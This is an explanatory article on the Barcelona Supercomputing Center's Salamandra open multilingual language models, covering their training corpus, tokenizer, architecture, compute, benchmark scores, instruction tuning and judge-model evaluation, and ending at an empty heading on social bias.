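# Salamandra: the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's open multilingual language models

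## The project, the release dates and the training corpus

Salamandra is a family of open large language models from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC), Spain's national supercomputing center. The models come in three sizes, with roughly 2, 7 and 40 billion parameters. BSC's Language Technologies Unit trained all three from scratch on computer code and text in 35 European languages. It gave extra weight to Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician, which BSC calls Spain's co-official languages. *Salamandra Technical Report* (Gonzalez-Agirre, Pàmies, Llop et al., 2025) gives the fullest account of how the unit trained the models.

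A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A parameter is one of the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, so "7B" means about seven billion parameters (nearer 7.8 billion in Salamandra's case). Training begins with plain text. Software feeds the model a passage, compares its prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters to make the real one more likely. One full pass over a set of text is an epoch. This stage produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained to follow requests. Instruction tuning trains the base model further on example requests and answers, so that people can use it as an assistant. Preference alignment, which none of the 2024 Salamandra models went through, comes after that and teaches a model which of two answers people prefer. Developers often use it to make a model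 refuse harmful requests.

### The unit, its machine and its funders

Few public research groups have the hardware for this kind of work. BSC hosts and operates MareNostrum 5, a supercomputer in the European Union's EuroHPC program. It trained Salamandra on the machine's graphics-processor partition, which has 1,120 nodes with four Nvidia H100 chips each and a peak speed of about 260 petaflops, or 260 quadrillion calculations per second. The machine was also new. In *Training an LLM from scratch*, Falcão (2025), a research engineer in the unit, dates its launch to June 2024 and recalls that the team had nowhere to test what it was developing.

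The governments of Catalonia and Spain funded Salamandra. Catalonia contributed through its Aina project, and Spain's ministry for digital transformation contributed through ILENIA, a language technology project in which BSC works with the research centers CENID, HiTZ and CiTIUS. The ministry's money came from NextGenerationEU, the European Union's recovery fund.

The motives were partly linguistic and partly legal. Falcão writes that ChatGPT was not good at Catalan or most other languages besides English, and that American companies dominated the field. BLOOM, an open multilingual model that Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues cite as a predecessor, dates from 2022, so Falcão overstates the case by saying that no open-source models trained on other languages existed at the time. Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues make the more defensible claim that most open models learn mainly from English text,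 and that even the makers of the well-known ones do not fully disclose their data or training methods.

For legal reasons, BSC trained its models from scratch instead of adapting someone else's. The EU's AI Act calls for providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Falcão argues that if BSC had built on a model with undisclosed training data, it could not have ensured that it was complying with that rule or with copyright law.

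### What came out when

BSC released the 2B and 7B Salamandra models in September 2024, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. Falcão and the *Salamandra* entry in the European Open Source AI Index, an online database that records how open AI models are, both give the month but not the day. The 40B base model followed under the name ALIA-40b. Falcão puts its release in December 2024, and the public launch came in January 2025.

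The technical report appeared in February 2025, five months after the first models. In it, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues describe the 40B model as still in training and report scores only for an intermediate checkpoint, although BSC had already released a 40B model by then. They also announce instruction-tuned versions of all three sizes but give the tuning data and settings only for the 2B and 7B. In June 2025, Falcão's timeline still listed the 40B only as a base model.

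The small models also changed in the meantime. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Salamandra Model Card* for the 7B base model, which lists the technical report as "coming soon", gives 7.8 trillion training tokens. The technical report gives 12.9 trillion and evaluates version 1.1 of the models, so benchmark scores in one document do not correspond to training figures in the other.

### Where the text came from

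BSC collected and processed the corpus between April 2023 and April 2024. It looked for sources relevant to the languages of Spain and the rest of Europe, and preferred text written by people. Most of the data came from the web. According to BSC's card, 66% of the tokens come from Colossal OSCAR, a multilingual corpus drawn from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly publishes copies of a large part of the public web. BSC used 20 of these snapshots, the oldest from 2015 and the newest from early 2024. StarCoder, a collection of program code, is the next largest source, at 12%. That figure apparently dates from before BSC halved the amount of code, since the card puts code at 6.4% of the final mix.

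Ungoliant, the software behind Colossal OSCAR, processed the web pages. It converts the text to a uniform encoding and identifies the language of each sentence. It then drops documents that are very short or whose language it cannot identify with confidence, and attaches quality warnings that later filters can use. Its last module checks for harmful content by computing each document's perplexity, a measure of how badly a small language model predicts the text. BSC used this score to filter the documents.

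Such filters cannot correct Common Crawl's bias toward English and pages hosted in the United States. Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues point out that its ranking favors pages that other sites link to, which are usually on US servers. From a multilingual site, it mostly takes the default version, which tends to be in English. They therefore added curated sources: parliamentary debates, court decisions, newspapers, film subtitles and national reference corpora. For Catalan, they used text in the Central, Valencian and Balearic dialects. Occitan has very little digital text, so they relied on a corpus from a local institute.

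A second pipeline, CURATE, processed everything outside Colossal OSCAR. It assigns a document to a language if more than half of its characters belong to that language, removes exact duplicates by comparing hashes (short fingerprints of the text), and gives each remaining document a quality score between 0 and 1. Few lines, very short sentences, long headers and footers, or heavy punctuation lower the score. BSC kept documents that scored above 0.8, but used a threshold of 0.2 for the three collections of specialist Spanish text it had gathered itself (biomedical, scientific and legal). A lower threshold keeps more text but also more noise. The main text of *Salamandra Technical Report* gives this exception, while its datasheet (a standard questionnaire about a dataset) presents 0.8 as the general threshold.

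The filtered corpus still contains repeated paragraphs and sentences, especially from web pages that share a template, and some documents appear in more than one source. Pornographic pages may be over-represented. BSC did not try to remove all of them, reasoning that very strict filters can also remove text by or about particular groups of people.

### How much of each language

After sampling, the corpus has about 2.25 trillion words in nearly two billion documents. BSC's card lists its size as 2.4 trillion tokens, or 33 terabytes. Together, these figures imply barely more than one token per word, which is very low for a tokenizer for 35 languages, so they probably reflect different versions of the corpus or different ways of counting. The table shows a selection of languages by number of words. Epochs are the number of times each language's text is included in one pass over the whole mix.

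| Language | Epochs | Words (billions) | Share of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 938.8 | 41.7% |
| Spanish | 2 | 373.0 | 16.6% |
| French | 1 | 148.4 | 6.6% |
| Code | 0.5 | 130.2 | 5.8% |
| German | 1 | 99.0 | 4.4% |
| Hungarian | 1 | 88.8 | 3.9% |
| Catalan | 2 | 39.1 | 1.7% |
| Galician | 2 | 7.2 | 0.32% |
| Basque | 2 | 5.0 | 0.22% |
| Occitan | 1 | 0.07 | 0.003% |

Catalan's 39.1 billion words are 19.6 billion words of text counted twice. Without any sampling, the whole corpus would hold about 2.17 trillion words, and Catalan would make up 0.90% of it. Doubling the four co-official languages adds 212 billion words and halving the code removes 130 billion, which brings the total to 2.25 trillion and Catalan's share to 1.74%. The share doesn't quite double because the total also grows. Spanish goes from 8.6% to 16.6% and Basque from 0.11% to 0.22%.

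Doubling only repeats existing text, so the model trains on the same 2.5 billion words of Basque twice. Even after doubling, the mix has about 190 English words for every Basque word and 24 for every Catalan word, and English is still the largest part of a corpus meant to serve Spain's languages. Occitan was not doubled, although Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues name it among the languages they prioritized.

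Hungarian has more words in the corpus than Portuguese or Italian, but far fewer documents. Its documents average about 7,500 words, compared with about 1,200 for English. Very long legal or literary texts could explain this, as could repetitive pages that the filters missed.

The sources disagree on whether BSC undersampled English. In the main text, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues write that they undersampled both English and code by half, and Falcão also describes both as undersampled. The table lists one full epoch for English and half an epoch only for code, and the datasheet and model card match the table. If the table's English word count is from before a cut, halving it would reduce English to about 26% of the mix. The full epoch is more likely, because the model card already listed English at 39% under a scheme that explicitly left all the other languages unchanged.

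Research before Salamandra had found that adding languages to a model of fixed size improves performance up to a point and then lowers it, especially for languages with plenty of text. This effect is known as the curse of multilinguality. Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues knew of this risk but accepted it because training on one language can improve a model's performance in related ones. They reasoned that other European languages offer a useful variety of grammar, and that a model can apply some of what it learns from them to the languages of Spain. They did not compare Salamandra with a model trained on a narrower mix, so the choice of 35 languages rests on earlier research and BSC's European remit.

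### What "open" covers

BSC publishes the weights (the trained parameters) under Apache 2.0, a license that allows anyone to use, change and redistribute the models, including commercially. BSC also says that its training and evaluation scripts are public, and both filtering pipelines are open source. According to the datasheet, the corpus "will not be released or distributed to third parties", and BSC leaves the remaining questions on distribution unanswered. BSC did not keep the raw, unfiltered data.

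Outsiders with enough computing power could put together a corpus similar to Salamandra's, but they could not check that it was the same. Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues list about eighty datasets for pre-training and instruction tuning combined, with links for most of them, and the biggest are available elsewhere. However, the legal and scientific Spanish collections are BSC's own, and some partners supplied text under legal agreements.

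The list of sources also changes from one document to the next. BSC's card for the 7B model lists "Spanish Crawling", a crawl of Spanish websites in the four co-official languages, as the third-largest source, with 3.3% of the tokens. The technical report, published a few months later, omits it. BSC's *Salamandra Model Card* for the 2B model lists a crawl of Bulgarian news sites that is missing from both. BSC may have dropped these crawls or filed them under other names. These discrepancies are a weakness because BSC trained from scratch partly to be able to account for the data.

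*Salamandra Technical Report* states that the corpus consists "exclusively" of open-access data, but open access means only that people can obtain a text. In its card, BSC notes that code from GitHub keeps its original licenses, some of them non-commercial, and acknowledges "legal uncertainties in web-scraped data". Anyone who wants to see the license of each source has to e-mail BSC. Falcão's slides describe the models as "fully open-source" and the data sources as "inspectable", with an asterisk on the second claim.

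The European Open Source AI Index assesses the 7B instruction-tuned model criterion by criterion. It lists downloadable weights for both the base and the tuned model, a recognized open-source license, a preprint, a datasheet and details of the hardware. According to the Index, the model card describes the pre-training corpus, but the corpus itself is "not readily available or linked", and neither is the tuning data. The Index and BSC do not disagree about the corpus. The Index entry, generated in April 2026, also records "No training code found". This seems to conflict with *Salamandra Technical Report*, which links to a Salamandra code repository and a separate one for the tokenizer. The Index may have missed them, though a link does not prove that a repository holds everything needed for a full training run.

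BSC says in its datasheet that it carried out no particular ethical review because the data is "mostly open and not particularly sensitive". It says that internal teams for evaluation and bias monitor ethical questions, and that it works closely with two outside bodies to audit its processes: the Observatori d'Ètica en Intel·ligència Artificial, a Catalan observatory, on ethics, and AESIA, Spain's agency for the supervision of AI, on the law. BSC's answer doesn't include the outcomes of any review or a link to the documentation, although the question covers both. Earlier in the datasheet, BSC warns that the web pages in the corpus may reveal people's finances, health or social security numbers.

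## The 2B and 7B base models: design, training and benchmark scores

Counting Basque text twice gave the models no new Basque to learn from, but BSC could also help the smaller languages by changing the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. BSC built Salamandra's tokenizer with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighboring pair into a new vocabulary entry. Merging stops when the vocabulary reaches a size chosen in advance, here 256,000 entries. Common words end up as one token, while rare words stay in pieces.

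A tokenizer's fertility is the average number of tokens it produces per word. Because a model writes one token at a time, lower fertility means it needs less computation to write the same text. Lower fertility also fits more text into the context window, the amount a model can take in at once, which is 8,192 tokens for both the 2B and the 7B.

### Equal amounts of every language

Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues trained the tokenizer on equal amounts of text, about 93 million words for each of the 35 languages and for code, 3.3 billion in all. Developers usually train a tokenizer on a random sample of the training corpus. Basque would make up about 0.2% of the words in such a sample and English more than 40%, so few Basque letter sequences would be frequent enough to get an entry. The equal split raises Basque to nearly 3%. Compared with a tokenizer trained on a random sample, it greatly lowered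 fertility for languages with little text, such as Basque, and raised it only slightly for English and Spanish. Fertility in each language came close to that of a 50,000-entry tokenizer trained on that language alone.

An equal split can make results worse for Galician. Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues attribute this to a reduction in Portuguese text, which helps with Galician because the two languages are so close. But by their own word counts, Portuguese makes up 2.2% of the final corpus and would rise to about 2.8% in an equal split, while Spanish, also a close relative of Galician, would fall from 16.6% to about 2.8%. If the random sample resembled the final corpus, the loss of Spanish text is the likelier cause.

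BSC borrowed several other tokenizer features from earlier models. The tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so "2025" becomes four tokens. This raises fertility but represents all numbers in the same way, which BSC hoped would help with arithmetic. The tokenizer breaks unknown characters into bytes, so it can encode any text. It also has entries for runs of spaces and tabs, which are common in program code.

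Garcia-Gilabert and colleagues at BSC turned Salamandra into a family of translation models for a competition that included non-European languages (*From SALAMANDRA to SALAMANDRATA*, 2025). They first extended the vocabulary, which was made for European languages and had limits when used for others.

### What the vocabulary costs

The model represents each input token with a list of numbers called an embedding. The 2B stores 2,048 numbers for each of its 256,000 vocabulary entries, so its input table has about 524 million parameters, which matches the figure on the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) model card. The model also uses a table of this size at the output to compute a score for every possible next token. Some developers reuse the input table for this, but BSC used a separate one. The published dimensions add up to the stated total of 2,253,490,176 parameters only with two tables.

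| | 2B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 24 | 32 |
| Numbers per token | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Both embedding tables | 1.05 billion | 2.10 billion |
| All other parameters | 1.20 billion | 5.67 billion |
| Embeddings as a share of the total | 47% | 27% |

The embedding tables for the vocabulary hold nearly half of the 2B's parameters. The 7B has 3.4 times as many parameters as the 2B in total, but 4.7 times as many without the embeddings. With a 32,000-entry vocabulary like that of Meta's Llama 2, the 2B's tables would take about 131 million parameters and leave some 900 million for additional or wider layers. Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues acknowledge that a large vocabulary burdens small models most. They chose one anyway to handle multilingual text, as the developers of BLOOM and Google's Gemma models had done with vocabularies of similar size.

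Both models otherwise follow the standard design for language models, the decoder-only Transformer, in which a stack of layers updates each token's representation using the tokens before it. Each layer has several attention heads that process the earlier tokens in parallel. The 2B has 16 heads, each with its own record of those tokens. The 7B has 32 heads that share eight records, which take a quarter of the memory that 32 separate records would need and speed up generation.

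### Training on 12.9 trillion tokens

A single chip can hold a full copy of the 2B during training, so BSC placed one on each of 256 H100s and gave each copy different text. The 7B was too large for this because training requires memory for both the parameters and the values used to adjust them, and MareNostrum 5's H100s have 64 gigabytes instead of the more common 80. BSC therefore split each layer of the 7B across the four chips of a node and ran 128 copies in parallel on 512 chips. BSC trained both models on about 4.2 million tokens per parameter update.

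The 2B model took 36 days to train, or about 221,000 chip-hours. The 7B took 49 days and at most 602,000 chip-hours, because BSC sometimes had only 256 chips available for it. These figures cover effective training time. Hardware failures repeatedly interrupted the runs on the new machine, and once it opened to other users, each restarted job had to wait in the queue.

Barcelona Supercomputing Center breaks down the token count on the current card for the 7B. The model first went through a corpus of 2.4 trillion tokens three times. BSC then replaced the English part of Colossal OSCAR with FineWeb-Edu, a set of English web pages that a filter had selected for educational content, and ran two passes over the resulting 2.68 trillion tokens. A final phase added 0.315 trillion:

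3 × 2.4 + 2 × 2.68 + 0.315 = 12.875 trillion

Each of the five main passes included the text in the co-official languages twice, so the model trained on the same Basque text about ten times before the final phase.

For that phase, BSC chose 315 billion tokens of what it considered its best data. Meta and Nvidia had finished training their own models in a similar way. The learning rate, which sets how much each adjustment changes the parameters, started at its lowest value from the main training and fell to a tenth of that.

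| Source | Share | Tokens (billions) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 55.51% | 175 | Knowledge and reasoning |
| Colossal OSCAR | 25.32% | 80 | Keeping the mix of languages |
| Wikipedia | 8.38% | 26 | Educational text in many languages |
| Aya Collection | 7.17% | 23 | Questions, answers and other tasks |
| StarCoder | 3.63% | 11 | Program code |

FineWeb-Edu is entirely in English, so more than half of the final phase was English, compared with about 40% of the main corpus. The larger share probably reflects how little filtered educational text existed in other languages. The Aya Collection covers nearly all of the 35 languages, but much of it is machine-translated, and Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the translations is uneven. They removed any datasets that were also in their benchmarks or their instruction-tuning data.

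### Two versions under one name

Material from late 2024 gives 7.8 trillion training tokens because it describes an earlier version of the models. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC)'s older model card for the 7B lists three passes and "two final rounds of 0.3B higher-quality tokens each". The three passes total 7.2 trillion tokens, so each final round must have used 0.3 trillion tokens, not 0.3 billion, to reach the stated total. BSC later trained the models further and replaced the files. The file history of *salamandra-7b* on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face labels the new weights "v1.1" and suggests that the change was made in January 2025. The name stayed the same, so copies of "salamandra-7b" downloaded a few months apart may be different models.

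The extra training helped the 7B most in Basque. Its score on a set of Basque trivia questions rose from 45.4 to 52.4, and its score on a test of Basque proficiency rose from 31.1 to 39.7. Its score on English story completion stayed at 79. Because BSC changed the number of passes, the English web text and the final phase together, the scores don't show which change mattered.

The 2B's results are harder to interpret. Its Catalan translation score rose from 14.7 on BSC's 2024 model card to 24.9 in version 1.1, while its score on easy English science questions fell from 74.1 to 72.1. Some of the translation gain may come from the evaluation software. Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues found that certain models scored 30 to 40 on the same translation test with one program but only 10 to 20 with vLLM, a faster one.

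According to FriendliAI, a company that hosts open models, BSC built a later instruction-tuned 7B model on version 1.1, which was trained on 12.875 trillion tokens, and has since extended the context window.

### How BSC tested the models

Most benchmarks for language models are in English, and many versions in other languages are machine translations. BSC therefore built IberoBench, which has 62 tasks in Spanish, Catalan, Basque, Galician and Portuguese. The tasks fall into ten categories, including common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension, translation and mathematics. BSC included only datasets that people had written, translated or thoroughly checked, because models that generate or translate test questions learned mostly from English and can introduce awkward phrasing and American assumptions. Some tasks exist in several languages, which allows direct comparison between them.

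BSC ran IberoBench and a set of English tasks in the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used open-source testing program. Every prompt contained five solved examples before the question, which suits a base model because it can pick up the pattern and continue it.

The table gives version 1.1 scores from *Salamandra Technical Report* alongside those of four rivals: two sizes of Google's Gemma-2, Meta's Llama-3.1 8B and EuroLLM 9B, another model for European languages. In story completion, the model chooses between two endings. Belebele, a reading test, offers four answers per question. In the mathematics test, the model must produce the exact number, so guessing gets almost nothing. The translation score is BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100 and has no chance level.

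| Test | Chance | Salamandra 2B | Gemma-2 2B | Salamandra 7B | EuroLLM 9B | Llama-3.1 8B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Basque | 50 | 59.0 | 53.2 | 66.1 | 50.4 | 56.9 | 62.4 |
| Stories, Galician | 50 | 65.0 | 62.9 | 74.1 | 71.9 | 67.8 | 71.5 |
| Stories, Catalan | 50 | 66.4 | 64.5 | 75.5 | 72.5 | 72.5 | 75.5 |
| Stories, Spanish | 50 | 64.7 | 69.9 | 74.3 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 76.9 |
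| Stories, English | 50 | 71.8 | 79.8 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 81.1 | 83.6 |
| Belebele, Basque | 25 | 23.2 | 41.9 | 46.8 | 37.0 | 61.6 | 80.8 |
| Belebele, Spanish | 25 | 23.8 | 64.2 | 51.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 | 87.6 |
| Belebele, English | 25 | 22.4 | 71.9 | 57.3 | 77.3 | 87.4 | 92.1 |
| Translation, Basque | – | 9.0 | 6.4 | 17.0 | 4.4 | 13.3 | 15.9 |
| Translation, Catalan | – | 24.9 | 23.9 | 30.6 | 29.8 | 27.9 | 30.8 |
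| Translation, Spanish | – | 20.1 | 20.6 | 23.4 | 23.7 | 22.9 | 24.6 |
| Mathematics, Basque | 0 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 18 |
| Mathematics, Spanish | 0 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 27 |

### Where the models are competitive

Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues claim "competitive performance when compared to similarly sized open-source models". For the 7B model, this is true in Basque, partly true in Catalan and Galician, and hard to defend in Spanish and English. The strongest competitor is Gemma-2 9B, which is somewhat larger and which Google trained partly to imitate a bigger model, an advantage that BSC points out. In Basque, the 7B and Gemma-2 9B each scored higher on six of the twelve tasks for which both have a score. Gemma scored higher on ten of thirteen tasks in Spanish and all sixteen in English.

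The 7B's clearest success is Basque story completion, where it scored 66.1. EuroLLM 9B scored no better than chance (50), and Llama-3.1 8B was only seven points above it, so the 7B had a command of Basque that most of its rivals lacked. BSC's decision to collect and repeat Basque text probably explains much of this, although no experiment separates its effect from the tokenizer's. The advantage disappears as the rivals' training data in a language grows. The 7B led in Galician, tied with Gemma in Catalan, and fell behind in Spanish and English.

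The Belebele results are the biggest problem for the claim. The 7B got about half of the Spanish questions right, while Gemma got nearly nine in ten. Even Mistral 7B, a French model of about the same size, scored 75.7. Of the seven rivals in the 7B's size class, only FLOR 6.3B, an earlier BSC model, did worse in Spanish. The 7B's strength in Basque didn't carry over to Belebele either, and Gemma beat it by 34 points on the Basque version. Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues write that Salamandra models struggle with Belebele in some languages but "excel in Basque evaluations" of reading. But on a separate Basque reading test, the 7B scored 33.5 and Llama-3.1 8B scored 45.5.

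The 2B scored at chance on Belebele in every language, as did the other small models except Gemma-2 2B. The format may be part of the reason, because the model has to give the letter of the right answer, which small base models often fail to do even when they can use the passage. On XQuAD, where the model writes out a short answer from a passage, the 2B scored 57.6 in Spanish. This is well behind Gemma-2 2B's 69.0, but high enough to show that the 2B can use the passage to some extent. Its large vocabulary can't fully explain its weakness, because Gemma's is about as large.

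Translation is a strength, though a narrower one than BSC suggests when it says the models "shine" there. In Basque, the 7B beat all rivals of its size, leading Gemma by one point. It was slightly behind Gemma in Catalan, Galician and Spanish, and trailed by more than two points in Portuguese. The 2B led its class in Basque, Catalan and Galician. Both models are poor at mathematics. The 7B solved 6% of school-level word problems in Spanish and 8% in Basque. Gemma-2 9B solved 27% of the Spanish problems, although BSC describes mathematics as a weak area for all the models it tested.

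BSC built the main benchmark, chose the models to compare with Salamandra and ran all the tests. The choice of languages favors a model designed for Spain, although people would also choose Salamandra for that use. All the other models date from 2024, and BSC left out Qwen, a Chinese model family that it describes elsewhere as one of the strongest open ones. "Competitive" therefore means competitive with the models BSC selected, as of early 2025.

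Small differences in score mean little. BSC found that the version of a software library, or the way the program spreads a model across chips, moves some scores by about 1.5%. For version 1.1 of the 7B, BSC's model card gives 68.8 on a Basque test of cause and effect, while the technical report gives 70.0. Some tests are also very short. WNLI has only 71 questions per language, so the 7B's jump from 38.0 to 57.8 in Basque between versions is a difference of 14 answers. The 7B's one-point lead in Basque translation is too small to take seriously, but its 3.7-point lead over Gemma in Basque stories is large enough, especially as it also won by several points on two other Basque common-sense tests.

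## The instruction-tuned 2B and 7B models: data, performance, bias and safety

BSC turned the 2B and 7B base models into assistants by training each for two epochs on 272,869 example conversations. Markers in the text separate the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model), the user's messages and the assistant's replies. Only the replies counted toward the training error, so the models learned to write answers rather than requests. Training the 7B this way took 16 hours on 32 chips, or about 500 chip-hours, compared with up to 602,000 for pre-training.

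### The example conversations

| Language | Examples | Share of all examples | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 183,265 | 67.2% | 63% |
| Spanish | 40,638 | 14.9% | 28% |
| Catalan | 35,444 | 13.0% | 45% |
| Portuguese | 11,198 | 4.1% | 0% |
| Basque | 1,622 | 0.6% | 0% |
| Galician | 702 | 0.3% | 0% |

Of the fourteen instruction-tuning datasets, eleven are human-generated and three are synthetic, written by language models. *Salamandra Technical Report* describes the collection as consisting mainly of human-generated datasets, but the synthetic ones supply 142,249 examples, or 52% of the total. Two of them, Alpaca-Cleaned and OpenOrca, contribute about 50,000 English examples each. BSC chose these two by tuning several versions of the model with different synthetic sets in place of some of the human data. It generated the third, RAG Multilingual, itself. The largest human source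 is OpenAssistant, a collection of multilingual conversations, with almost 49,000 examples. Native speakers checked a sample of the examples.

BSC concentrated on Catalan, Spanish and English. It added a little Basque, Galician and Portuguese after finding that data in other Iberian languages helped the main three, but it doesn't guarantee performance in the added languages. Basque and Galician therefore had much less priority than in pre-training. Of the 702 Galician examples, 505 come from a translation dataset.

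BSC had first tuned experimental models on all the open instruction data for the 35 pre-training languages, but their results in the target languages got worse. It also lacked the capacity to check that much data or test the models thoroughly in every language. BSC published no scores for these models, so the size of the drop is unknown. Either poor data or competition between languages could explain it.

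Few open datasets include system prompts, so BSC wrote its own. In many OpenAssistant conversations, the assistant gives a name or describes who developed it. To keep Salamandra from adopting the wrong identity, BSC put a matching system prompt before each of these conversations instead of deleting the passages. This taught the models to take their identity from the prompt. BSC also added generic system prompts at random to conversations where they were irrelevant, because prompts had influenced earlier versions' answers too much. People translated all these prompts into the other tuning languages. According to BSC, the models can now follow a system prompt in one language while talking to the user in another, without reverting to the prompt's language.

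The tuning ended there, without preference alignment. BSC prepared a version of the 7B for a Catalan government event on AI tools for public administration, and Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Salamandra Model Card (Aina Hack)* calls that version "a first proof-of-concept". BSC later added preference alignment to the 7B and the 40B. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *ALIA-40b-instruct Model Card* describes the 2026 version of the 40B.

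The European Open Source AI Index found no links to the tuning data in the 7B's model card, but the technical report links to seven of the fourteen datasets and cites the other seven.

BSC also built a vision prototype by connecting the tuned 7B to SigLIP, a Google image encoder, and training the combination on 6.1 million examples. It accepts images and video, but BSC demonstrates it only with hand-picked examples.

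### Better at multiple choice, worse at translation

BSC tested the tuned models on the same benchmarks as the base models, again with five solved examples in each prompt. The tuned versions improved on nearly half the tasks. The table compares the 7B with Gemma-2 9B before and after tuning.

| Test | Salamandra 7B base | Salamandra 7B tuned | Gemma-2 9B base | Gemma-2 9B tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
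| Belebele, Spanish | 51.6 | 68.8 | 87.6 | 90.0 |
| Belebele, Basque | 46.8 | 60.7 | 80.8 | 81.1 |
| XQuAD, Spanish | 72.3 | 63.2 | 77.8 | 72.2 |
| Stories, Basque | 66.1 | 65.1 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
| Translation, Catalan | 30.6 | 20.5 | 30.8 | 30.2 |
| Translation, Spanish | 23.4 | 15.0 | 24.6 | 24.4 |
| Translation, Basque | 17.0 | 11.0 | 15.9 | 15.8 |
| Mathematics, Galician | 6 | 3 | 23 | 2 |

Tuning raised the 7B's score by 17 points on the Spanish version of Belebele, a multiple-choice test, but lowered it by nine on XQuAD, which requires written answers. Better understanding of the passages should have raised both scores, so tuning probably taught the model to handle multiple-choice questions. In a separate experiment, BSC moved the right answer to a set of science questions through positions A to D and measured how strongly each model favored A. On the easier questions, tuning reduced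 the effect size from 0.23 to 0.01 in the 7B and from 0.79 to 0.05 in the 2B, where 0 means no preference. Yet the tuned 2B still got only 29% of the Spanish Belebele questions right, barely above chance.

The fall in translation is harder to interpret because of how BLEU works. For each length *n* from one to four words, BLEU computes *p*ₙ, the share of *n*-word sequences in the model's output that also appear in a human reference translation. It then combines the four shares:

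BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a penalty that falls below 1 when the output is shorter than the reference. Extra text lowers all four shares. If a model writes a perfect 20-word translation and adds 20 words of commentary, its score drops from 100 to just under 50. A correct translation also scores low on BLEU if its wording differs from the reference.

Extra or reformatted text could account for much of Salamandra's drop in scores. On a test of adapting sentences between Catalan and its Valencian variety, the 7B model's score fell from 91.6 to 51.5. The two varieties are so similar that copying the input should score well, so weaker translation ability could hardly explain a 40-point drop.

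But the test's format can't fully explain the drop in ordinary translation. After tuning, Gemma-2 9B, EuroLLM 9B, Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral 7B all scored within a point of their base versions on the same Catalan test. Salamandra's tuning data even included nearly 5,000 translation examples from FLORES, the collection the test comes from. *Salamandra Technical Report* calls the decrease "particularly worrying" and does not determine its cause.

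### Using another model as the judge

BSC also had a language model grade the tuned models' answers. BSC rewrote six kinds of benchmark task as ordinary requests and passed each answer to Prometheus-2 8x7B, an open model trained to grade answers in English. Prometheus-2 received the request, the answer and a scoring guide in English, but no reference answer. Depending on the criterion, it gave a score from 1 to 5 or a score of 0 or 1.

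The tested models saw each task in three different wordings, which allowed BSC to measure how much the wording affected the scores. For task item *i*, with score *S*ᵢⱼ for wording *j* and average *S̄*ᵢ, the variance is

Vᵢ = (1/3) × Σⱼ (Sᵢⱼ − S̄ᵢ)²

BSC averaged this over all items, so a low figure means steady performance. For endings to Spanish stories, the 7B's figure was 0.78 and Gemma-2 9B's was 0.37, so the quality of the 7B's endings depended more on how the request was worded, at least in the judge's scores.

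The next table sets the benchmark results beside the judge's scores for Catalan translation and Galician mathematics. All the models in it are instruction-tuned.

| Model | Catalan translation, BLEU | Accuracy of translation into Catalan, judge (1–5) | Galician mathematics, benchmark | Galician mathematics, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salamandra 2B | 19.4 | 4.09 | 2% | 64% |
| Salamandra 7B | 20.5 | 4.14 | 3% | 67% |
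| FLOR 1.3B | 12.9 | 2.18 | 0% | 32% |
| Mistral 7B | 25.3 | 4.00 | 2% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 27.9 | 4.13 | 2% | 97% |
| EuroLLM 9B | 30.4 | 4.21 | 4% | 94% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 30.2 | 4.34 | 2% | 98% |

The tuned 7B scores about ten BLEU points below Gemma and EuroLLM in Catalan, but the judge model, Prometheus-2, rates it level with Llama, slightly ahead of Mistral and only 0.2 points out of five behind Gemma. Both results can be right, because Prometheus-2 can give full marks to a good translation that uses different words from the reference or comes with an introductory sentence, while BLEU penalizes both. The 7B probably still translates well but no longer presents the translation in the form the benchmark requires. This would matter little in a chat window but a lot in software that inserts the output directly into a document.

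The mathematics results differ because the models faced different tasks. In the benchmark, five solved examples lead the model to give the final number directly, and only an exact match counts. Tuned models tend to explain their answers first. The judge's version requires the steps as well as the result, as shown by prompts from a later BSC model card reproduced by FriendliAI ("Give me the answer step by step"). Language models are usually more accurate when they write out their working. Gemma's fall from 23% to 2% after tuning is therefore mostly a failure of the benchmark, as is any apparent win for Salamandra over Gemma in mathematics.

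However, the judge's scores are too high. FLOR 1.3B solved none of the Galician problems before or after tuning, yet Prometheus-2 marked 32% of its answers correct. Without a reference answer, the judge has to solve each problem itself or rely on how convincing the solution looks. Salamandra's 67% is probably too high as well. The gap between that score and Gemma's 98% is a better guide, and it confirms that Salamandra is weak at mathematics.

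Prometheus-2 also barely distinguished between Salamandra's two sizes. For understanding a Spanish passage, it gave the 2B 3.41 and the 7B 3.38, although the 7B did far better on Belebele. The two models learned from the same conversations and may write in a similar style, which Prometheus-2 could be rewarding. In Basque, it rated the 2B's story endings above the 7B's, at 2.44 and 2.14, although the 7B chose the right ending more often in the benchmark, by 65.1% to 56.3%. Writing an ending is a different skill from recognizing one, but Prometheus-2 was trained on English evaluations, so its Basque scores are doubtful. BSC noticed problems when the model graded other languages by unfamiliar criteria. BSC had not yet developed a full human evaluation that could settle these disagreements.

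### Social bias in English and Spanish

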